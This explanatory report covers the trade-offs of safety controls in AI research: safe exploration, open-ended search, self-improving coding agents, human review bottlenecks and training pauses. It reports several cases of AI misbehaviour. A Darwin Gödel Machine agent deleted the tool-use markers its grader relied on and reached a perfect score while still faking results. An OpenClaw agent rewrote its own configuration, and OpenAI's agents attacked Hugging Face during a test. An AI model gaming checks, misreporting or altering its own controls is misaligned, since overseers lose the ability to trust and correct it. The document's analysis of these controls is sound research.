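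The system does most of its exploring in a model of the car that it learns from real driving. There, an attempt ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the system receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have received from then on. The system therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can do better by itself. It also gets a bonus for trying actions whose results the model can't predict well.

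Wendl and colleagues trained the real car with SOOPER five times. By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy, and it stayed within the safety limit throughout. SOOPER also stayed within the limits in five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had learned under slightly wrong physics. On each task, no other method that stayed within the limits clearly outperformed it.

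These tests compare SOOPER with other safety methods, so they don't show whether the car would have learned faster without a limit. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares constrained robots with robots trained by a standard method without constraints. The constrained robots stayed safe throughout training, learned about as fast or faster, and reached similar final performance. One likely reason for their learning speed is that the constraints ruled out many actions from which the robots would have learned nothing useful.

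The study also found that a looser form of constraint led to faster learning than a stricter one on every task. Violations were generally fewer or about as frequent with the looser form, except at the very beginning. In air hockey, the robot learned to hit the puck harder and more accurately, though its faster movements may have caused small violations that its safety model didn't predict.

Allowing small violations has some theoretical support. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that, in tasks with a limited number of situations and actions, a learner that may slightly exceed its safety limits needs about as much experience as a learner without limits. Similarly, in the website example, a small tolerance for losses was enough to make learning possible with a modest penalty.

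In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues compared seven safety methods on eight simulated tasks and found that none was best on all of them. Learning safely from images remained largely unsolved. The race car also had advantages that many systems lack. People gave it a simulator and a safe starting policy, and they could start a new attempt whenever one ended.

### Which costs last

The controls that delay learning by a roughly fixed amount are those that loosen as evidence comes in. A company's limit on losses matters less once the learner has identified the good options, and SOOPER's cautious policy takes over less often as the model of the car improves. The delay can still be too long for a short project, since 900 safe choices may be too many for a team that can make only 1,000.

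A control that doesn't change with what the learner finds out causes losses indefinitely. Suppose a company keeps showing its old website to one visitor in ten, even after a new one has proved better. If the old website has an average payoff of 0.5 per visitor and the new one 0.6, the company loses an average of 0.01 per visitor, or 10,000 over a million visitors. With a complete ban on new websites, it would lose ten times as much. If a person has to approve every action, each step also adds to the hours of work, even after the learner has stopped making mistakes.

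When a single mistake can be final, a learner may need a mentor or a safe starting policy to learn at all. Unrestricted exploration is then a poor baseline for comparison, because a learner that destroys itself early saves no time. It is more useful to compare different sources of help, such as an expert who is available for questions and a simulator that takes a year to build.

Developers need more evidence before they loosen a control that prevents fatal mistakes than one that prevents small losses. To be 95% confident that the risk of a fatal mistake is below one in a thousand per step, a developer would need about 3,000 steps in a row without one, under conditions like those the system will face later.

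## Can a search for new ideas be controlled without making it less inventive?

Open-ended search keeps producing new and varied things without a fixed target. Biological evolution and scientific research both work this way, and some AI researchers want computers to invent new AI methods this way too. People can limit what such a search tries, as they limit a robot to prevent accidents, but they don't know in advance which attempts will matter. A control that removes dangerous ideas may also remove an odd one that would have led to a discovery.

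The steps towards a discovery often look nothing like the discovery. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You have to push your fingers further in before you can free them. Anyone who measured progress by how far the fingers had come out would reject that move. Lehman and Stanley call a problem *deceptive* when rewarding progress towards the goal leads the search away from it.

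### A maze that misleads

Lehman and Stanley built a deceptive problem for a simulated robot. A small neural network steered the robot through a maze, using six distance sensors and a rough compass that pointed to the exit. An evolutionary algorithm bred the networks by copying the highest scorers with random changes and testing the results. The usual score would be how close the robot finished to the exit. But the mazes had dead ends near the exit, and in the harder maze the robot first had to move well away from the exit to reach it.

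Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the exit. It records where each robot stops and gives a high score to a robot that stops far from the others:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μ_k are the k nearest recorded positions. These come from the current robots and an archive of earlier ones whose positions were unusual at the time. Suppose k is 3 and we use plain distances (the experiment squared them). A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 units from its neighbours, scores 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, at distances of 20, 25 and 30 units, scores 25, even if it is further from the exit.

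The table compares the two scores with one assigned at random, over 40 runs each.

| What the score rewards | Easier maze, runs solved | Average attempts needed | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 | – | 4 |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing at random. It succeeded in three of 40 runs, and a run could last 250,000 attempts. At that rate, a researcher would spend about three million attempts on failed runs before the first success. Successful runs of novelty search took about 35,000 attempts on average.

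People still controlled novelty search by choosing what counted as different. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot's final position only by its distance from the exit, the search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in opposite corners could then count as identical, so the search missed useful steps.

The outer walls mattered even more. With two of them removed, a robot could score highly for novelty by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. The walls had ruled out endless new behaviour that didn't help solve the maze, without directing the robots to the goal. In this case, a restriction made the search more inventive in the way the researchers cared about.

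### Breeding pictures by taste

People can also guide a search without naming a goal. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the pictures they liked from a small set, and the computer produced altered copies to choose from next. A small neural network generated each picture by calculating the shade of every point from its position. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that the site had almost 10,000 images and more than 1,000 users after seven years.

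In *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) then tried to breed some of these images again by making each one the target of a new search with the same algorithm. The search failed to reproduce many of them. Because the algorithm had produced these images before, Woolley and Stanley blame the failures on setting a target in advance.

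The experiment is good evidence that similarity to the target was a poor guide, and that people's choices had led to images that this guide missed. It doesn't show that following one's taste is a faster way to get a particular picture, because the people who first bred the images weren't aiming for them either. If a million attractive images were possible, all equally likely, and users found 10,000 of them, a second Picbreeder would have only a 1% chance of producing any given one. The result also depends on how the computer measures similarity, since a measure that recognised wings or eyes might reward better steps than one that compared the shade of each point.

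In later work, Woolley and Stanley combined human choice with novelty search in a deceptive maze. A person picked the behaviours that looked interesting and could ask the computer for descendants unlike anything seen so far. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) take this as a sign that human input can make a search more efficient. They also warn that having a person choose at every step can be too expensive, and suggest training a model to predict people's choices, as in RLHF.

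The route to a result may also affect what people can build on it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares Picbreeder networks with networks trained by standard methods to draw the same pictures. It hypothesizes that training towards a specific objective tends to fragment a network's knowledge and make behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. For example, two networks might draw the same face, but one has a single setting that widens both eyes, while the other has a separate setting for each eye, and changing one also bends the mouth. Further search would produce a good new face much more easily from the first network.

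If this holds for large models, test scores could fail to reveal a difference that slows later progress. But the Picbreeder networks are tiny, and they had a different training method from the others as well as no fixed target, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

### Choosing incentives instead of results

Designers of an open-ended search have only indirect control over what it produces. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what designers want, what their search rewards, and what the resulting systems pursue. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction. Humans came to pursue food and sex because doing so helped them survive and reproduce, but they now also overeat and use contraception. A designer who wanted intelligence but rewarded only survival might get intelligence along with many unplanned motives.

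Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such departure as a failure. They argue that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, came from humans going beyond the incentives that shaped them. This makes it harder to say what control should achieve, because a rule that kept every product tied to the original incentive could also prevent the best results.

Past attempts to steer such processes have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without solving the problem they were brought in for.

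Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the choice designers face by comparing two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The free society seems likely to make more discoveries, including better weapons, while the controlled one might never reach its goal.

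The metaphor combines decisions about what scientists study and what they publish, which a society can make separately. For example, a society could let scientists choose their own topics but restrict publication of the few findings that would help someone build a weapon. This would slow the exchange of some ideas, but nobody would have to predict which topics will lead to the technology.

Ecoffet and colleagues say they offer few confident recommendations because existing experiments don't show whether people can control open-ended search without losing its benefits. They propose running a search for a while, then splitting it into copies that continue with different random choices. If the copies end up with similar results, designers can hope to predict what their incentives will produce. If not, designers can learn little about one run by testing another.

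### Does novelty rule out safety?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take a firmer line, arguing that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents. They accept that open-endedness could have large benefits. Hughes and colleagues (2024), whose definition they use, argue that it is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence. One reason is that some problems can't be solved by pursuing a specified objective, as the maze illustrates.

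The definition requires a system's output to be both *novel* and *learnable*. It is novel if an observer who stopped learning today would always find some later output harder to predict. It is learnable if watching the system for longer improves the observer's predictions. Static on a television screen doesn't meet the definition because, although it is unpredictable, viewers learn nothing from watching it.

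Sheth and colleagues conclude that a single safety test can't cover such a system. Let R_t(A) be the harm that an inspector at time t expects from an output A, and let ε be the most that the inspector will accept. The danger is that for some later output A′

$$R_t(A)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad R_t(A')>\varepsilon$$

In that case, approving the first output gives reviewers little information about the second. This is a strong reason to test throughout a search, but it doesn't prove that harmful outputs will appear, because an output can be surprising and harmless. For example, AlphaGo Zero found moves that surprised professional players, but it could only make legal moves in Go.

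Sheth and colleagues go further, claiming that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They support this with examples rather than a proof. In one example, an agent system called OpenClaw reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its collection of add-on skills grew to over 5,400, and a security audit found 512 weaknesses in the collection. Safety fell behind growth in this case, but the example doesn't show that this was unavoidable. The maze is a counterexample to any general rule that restrictions reduce useful novelty, because the search succeeded more with its outer walls than without them.

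Some critics think that safety controls will either fail or remove the benefits of open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues reply that they would allow more freedom in art and games, and want tighter limits where a failure could be severe or permanent. This is more practical than the triangle because it ties the amount of control to the possible harm.

### A program that rewrites its own code

A *Gödel machine* is a theoretical program that changes its own code once it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with tests and added an archive inspired by evolution.

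They began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The language model itself never changed. The agent could change only the code around it, such as its instructions, its tools and the order in which it worked. Each round went as follows:

1. The system chose a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model read records of the parent's test attempts and proposed one general improvement.
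3. The parent implemented the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempted ten programming tasks, and more if it did well enough.
5. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent rose with an agent's score and fell with the number of working children it already had. If α is the share of tasks an agent solved and n the number of its working children, its weight in the draw was

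$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and had four working children got a weight of 0.10. One that solved 30% and had no children got 0.12, so it was slightly more likely to be chosen as a parent.

The best of the 80 new agents used several improved methods, such as replacing a short passage instead of rewriting a whole file, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The table gives the best scores, in percent, on subsets of two programming tests, and the results of versions of the system that each lacked one part.

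| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Always changes the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |

The version that always changed the latest agent made almost no progress, because one bad change harmed every agent after it. The version that always changed the best agent avoids that problem, so comparing it with the full system is a fairer test of whether weaker agents are worth keeping. On SWE-bench, it scored about ten points lower than the full system. The full system's best agent had ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

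The size of this advantage is uncertain. On Polyglot, the eight-point lead is four tasks out of 50. Three Polyglot runs of the full system gave similar scores, but Zhang and colleagues report only one score for each alternative. Running the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version that always changed the latest agent cost about $10,000.

Some of the gain came from choosing agents by their scores on a small set of tasks. On the full Polyglot test, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The improvements found on SWE-bench also raised a newer language model's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but those found on Polyglot raised the scores of two other models by only about one point.

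### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that kept it from affecting the computer outside, and set strict time limits. They monitored the changes and could use the archive to trace each agent back to the first. The agents could not change the rule for choosing parents. None of these safeguards specified how the agents should become better programmers. The researchers found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

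The researchers did find cheating in a further experiment, where the language model sometimes reported made-up results for tests it had not run. They asked the system to fix this and scored agents by how well they avoided it. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code added special markers to the record. If the model's own text contained these markers, the scoring program counted this as faked tool use.

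One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but it no longer had any markers to copy, so the scoring program couldn't detect the problem. Another agent reduced the fault without cheating and scored 1.67, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have chosen the version that cheated.

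Zhang and colleagues discovered this by looking at what the agent had changed. They had also hidden the scoring code from the agents, because cheating was more common when the agents could see it. But the score depended on markers in code that the agents could still edit. Moving the markers out of that code would have prevented this kind of cheating without blocking any legitimate repair.

### Successors that can change more

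Later systems give the search more freedom or change how it chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. For example, an agent that solves 40% of its tasks but has descendants that solve 55% may be a better parent than one that solves 50% and has weaker descendants. This gives developers a reason to keep agents whose own scores don't yet reflect their value.

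*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, another 2026 system, as able to change its own procedure for making changes, and reports improvements in several fields. Such a system might find a better way to improve itself than its designers did. It also has fewer fixed parts for people to rely on, so they have to decide which parts it must not be able to change.

Instructions are a weak control if the system can rewrite them, however well people write them. Sheth and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

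### Where to place the controls

Controls on the environment limit what a search can affect. The maze's walls and the sandbox both left the choice of method open, and neither required anyone to recognise a promising idea. But a search can only discover what its environment allows. An agent without internet access, for instance, can't learn to use websites.

Controls on the selection rule determine which attempts later ones build on, so mistakes here can do the most damage to inventiveness. Rewarding closeness to the exit nearly stopped progress in the harder maze, and always choosing the best agent seems to have held back the coding system. People can still exclude dangerous candidates, but they should avoid rejecting others just because they look useless. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much each new result may differ from the last, so that reviewers can keep up. This would allow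 small steps but could block a discovery that needs a large one.

Controls on release let the search continue while restricting which results can leave it. They also take reviewers much less time than approving every step. The coding system produced its 80 agents in about 40 rounds of two. If a person had to spend a working day checking each round before the next could start, the run would take about eight weeks instead of two, even if the computer ran each round overnight. Checking only the agent chosen for release, and the changes that led to it, might take a few days.

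That saving is safe only if the search can't do harm before the check. The work of a coding agent in a secure sandbox can wait for review. If a search involves testing ideas on real patients or public computer networks, people have to control the experiments, because a decision about release would come too late to prevent harm.

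## Do people hold back AI research that AI now helps to do?

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. People still choose what to work on, judge the findings and approve many of the steps in between. As the models get faster, these human steps take up a growing share of the time. Whether removing a human step speeds up research depends on what the person contributes to it.

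### The slowest part sets the limit

Suppose a researcher needs 100 hours for a project. AI then takes over 80 hours of the work and does it ten times faster, in 8 hours, while the researcher still needs 20 hours for the rest. The project now takes 28 hours, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if people do a share h of the work and AI makes the rest s times faster,

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{s}}$$

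Even if the AI took no time, the researcher would still need 20 hours, so speeding up the AI alone can't make the project more than 5 times faster. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Giving the AI half of the researcher's remaining work, at its original speed, raises the speed-up to 5.3.

The formula assumes each step waits for the one before it. A researcher with several projects can work on one while the AI works on another. Each project still takes 28 hours from start to finish, but the researcher can complete one every 20 hours of their own work.

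The same reasoning helps to interpret a much-quoted figure from Anthropic, which reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, modeled what this implies for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result needs coding and other work in a fixed ratio, then code output can at most double, however fast coding becomes. For an eightfold rise, coding would have had to take up at least seven-eighths of their time.

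More likely, researchers now use code for jobs that weren't worth the effort before, so the average line adds less. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, according to The Decoder.

### When skipping a review loses time

Checking the AI's work, like reviewing a finished system, saves time only if it takes less time than the later repairs it prevents. Suppose the check takes 5 of the researcher's 20 hours, and a serious fault takes almost no time to fix early but 20 hours of a person's time later. Skipping the check then saves time only if fewer than a quarter of projects have such a fault. If 30% do, skipping it raises the average time per project from 28 hours to 29.

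Faster AI reduces the time lost to some mistakes. If a team runs ten two-hour experiments before noticing that they all rest on a wrong result, it loses 20 hours of computer time. With an AI ten times faster, it loses two. The time a person spends finding the wrong result doesn't shrink in the same way, unless the AI can do that too. A team with fast models can therefore stop checking results that are easy to redo, but it still saves time by checking the ones whose faults are hard to trace.

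### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Most figures about how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies themselves. METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside check. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computation and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a longer list from METR's report, which includes staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews.

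In conclusions published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based partly on an index that Anthropic calculates from its models' test scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

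METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled from 1.0 to 2.0, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2.

Researchers used the models mainly as assistants. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

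The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and a model can improve faster on those than on other work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 30% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. On the other hand, METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR could include newer models that Anthropic had not released.

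Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) adds that Anthropic denied a small number of METR's requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that details of what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

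METR's findings are still better evidence than a company's own account, because outsiders chose the questions and reached the conclusions. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But Anthropic made all this progress with people directing the work, so the study shows that research can speed up a great deal under human direction, but not how fast Anthropic would have gone with less direction.

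### Why employees' estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The table compares this estimate with Anthropic's other figures.

| Evidence from Anthropic | Increase | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|
| Slack polls, October 2026 | about 12 times | Staff's estimates of their own productivity |
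| Code added, spring 2026 | 8 times | Amount of code per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
| Survey of 130 staff, March 2026 | 4 times | Median estimate of the gain in output from one model |
| Index of test scores, since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Pace of improvement in the models |

METR considered the Slack answers very weak evidence, since people had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. The bottleneck formula implies that if AI made part of the work 12 times faster but the whole only twice as fast, the part AI did not speed up was about 45% of the original work. That part could include meetings and waiting for experiments to finish, as well as human judgement. Both figures could therefore be right, though how fast a model improves also depends on computation and on how hard the next idea is to find.

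People are also poor at estimating how much time AI saves them. *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a Language Log post, quotes the results of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

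Those programmers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, it estimated a change of no more than 4% for newly recruited programmers, with a margin of error that included both a speedup and a slowdown. In February 2026, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up such programmers by then, but that the experiment could no longer measure by how much because it had lost many of the people and tasks that may have benefited most. The gap between what programmers believed and what the first trial measured is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

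The question is also hard to answer. A researcher who used to make one chart a week and now makes twelve may have hardly any more insight. In its May 2026 survey of AI users, METR asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced, and warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Earlier that month, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

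### Choosing what to work on

People usually spend little time choosing a direction compared with the length of the project that follows, and a good choice can prevent whole projects from being wasted. Suppose one idea in ten works, and AI agents need ten days to test each. Without guidance, the first success takes 100 days on average. If a researcher spends a day on each choice and raises the success rate to three in ten, the average falls to about 37 days.

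When agents work faster, the same advice can slow them down. If a test takes one day, the agents need 10 days to succeed without the researcher's advice and about 7 with it. If a test takes a tenth of a day, they need one day without the advice and almost four with it. The advice stops saving time once a test takes less than half a day. This holds only if the agents can recognise a success themselves and there are enough processors to try everything.

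*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated "research intern" that still relies on people to direct it and set research priorities. The system carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building such a system, based on its own measurements.

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. Assuming the agents would otherwise have failed or taken longer, this help sped up the research. How many tasks one researcher can support depends on how long each intervention takes. If six tasks in ten need half an hour of help, one researcher can support about 26 tasks in an eight-hour day. If those six need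 two hours each, the researcher can support only six or seven tasks a day. The reported share also excludes failed tasks, which someone has to notice and deal with.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each part of the work, so the ratings could repeat the company's own oversights about what counts as leading.

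By a rough calculation, if the 26% took no time and the rest continued at its old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, and that AI caused most of the change, then much of the gain must come from AI helping with work that people lead. This fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR. That would also mean a developer can gain a lot from AI long before handing over the direction of research.

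### Judging whether the work is any good

AI agents do best when a computer can score their work. The agents that looked for ways to repair faults in small language models had a set of tests to guide them, and they beat experienced researchers who proposed ideas but couldn't test them. Much research has no such score, so someone has to decide whether an experiment answers the question, whether the comparison is fair and whether the finding is worth knowing.

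In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

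Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail. The original authors also knew how they had approached the question, which may have made them stricter towards a different answer. Still, the test separates the ability to build everything an experiment needs from the ability to produce research that an expert accepts. Counts of code or completed tasks combine the two, although an agent can have the first without the second.

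A faster agent helps little if experts can't keep up with judging its papers. Suppose an expert needs a day to judge a paper, and one paper in twenty is good. If an agent writes one paper a night, the expert finds about one good paper in a month of twenty working days. Writing ten papers a night adds nothing, because the expert can still read only one a day. Raising the share of good papers to one in five would bring four a month. At ten papers a night, so would a quick first check that removes three-quarters of the papers without losing any good ones. People who develop better checks may therefore speed up research more than people who develop faster agents.

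### Approving every change

Software companies have already run into this problem with code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company of several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its technology chief gave the engineers a year to double the number of *pull requests* they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which the company merges once the change is accepted.

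Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, partly because of changes that affected the whole company. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, adjusting for such changes, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Developers made only about 12% more pull requests when they first adopted the tools, and the number grew as they gained experience.

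Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The table shows how reviews changed.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
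| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. Each reviewer commented on about the same number per month as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the company had required written comments on the same share of pull requests as before, and reviewers had kept to this pace, the total could have grown only about 1.5-fold. That would have prevented most of the growth, so the company allowed less human review per pull request.

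The company's losses are less clear. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss undiscovered faults, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Pull requests that fixed bugs also grew faster than pull requests overall, and the company's records don't show whether those bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

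Approvals caused some delay. Average review time rose by roughly 12% after a developer started using AI. Spending per developer on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, so the company spent much more on the tool for each change.

The company provided AI tools without limits on use, so He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The gains were also much larger in code begun since 2022 than in older code, where the increase was small enough to be due to chance. An AI laboratory may gain more or less than this, and its mistakes can do more damage. Undoing a bad change to a web page takes minutes, but a faulty change to a training program may waste weeks of computation before anyone notices.

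### Would research keep speeding up by itself?

If people are the bottleneck, removing them might let each generation of AI build the next one faster, without limit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when this would happen. They call it a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds more researchers or computation for training.

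Their model follows a loop. Better training methods produce a more capable model, the model adds to the research effort, and the extra effort leads to better methods. The loop sustains itself if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here g_A is the growth rate of *algorithmic efficiency*, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency rises as developers need less computation to reach the same capabilities. The ratio of the two growth rates measures how much progress extra effort brings. The next factor is the percentage by which research effort rises when a model's capabilities rise by 1%. The last is the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency improves by 1%.

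With invented values of 1.2, 0.5 and 1, the product is 0.6. A 10% improvement in methods then leads to another of about 6%, then 3.6%, and the improvements keep shrinking toward zero. If models helped more with research and the middle factor rose to 0.9, the product would be 1.08, and each improvement would lead to a slightly larger one.

People mainly affect the middle factor, and they can weaken it, as in the earlier project. If the researcher's 20 hours never shrink, making the AI 1% faster speeds up the project by about 0.8% at first. Once the AI is ten times faster, another 1% speeds up the project by only 0.3%, and once it is a hundred times faster, by only 0.04%. The loop can therefore be strong for a while and then fade, unless AI also takes over more of the human work.

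The same thing can happen inside the training methods. Cunningham and colleagues imagine two processes that use equal amounts of computation, of which AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated all the computation that process uses, the total would only halve. They expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, than in designing new models, where checking takes many. Progress could then come in spurts that stall when the easy gains run out. They also note that AI might get much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful for other work.

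One estimate from public data is that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the ability of AI models, made that research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, a ten-point gain makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15%. By this estimate, the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, though the effect had been growing.

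The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports have proved unreliable. If they are too high, the loop is weaker than estimated. METR's later finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled doesn't contradict the estimate, because a single large gain from AI assistance could double the pace without causing further acceleration. The estimate and the finding are not fully independent, since Tom Cunningham works at METR. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the study and was not confident in it.

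Even with no people involved, AI agents would have to wait for processors. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation for experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. When computation is the scarce resource, a person's judgement can be worth waiting for. If an experiment would occupy a thousand processors for a week, a researcher who takes a day to recognise that it can't work frees most of that processor time for something better, provided the processors have other work in the meantime.

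## What does pausing development cost?

In 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models, and Anthropic postponed training its next large model by at least six weeks. Both companies continued other research in the meantime. The cost of a pause therefore depends on how long it lasts, which work stops, and how much of the lost progress the remaining work can recover.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

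The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have hacking abilities that count as critical under its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

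OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it put its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that other research, training and customer products continued. Many Astra jobs had to wait longer, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety research first.

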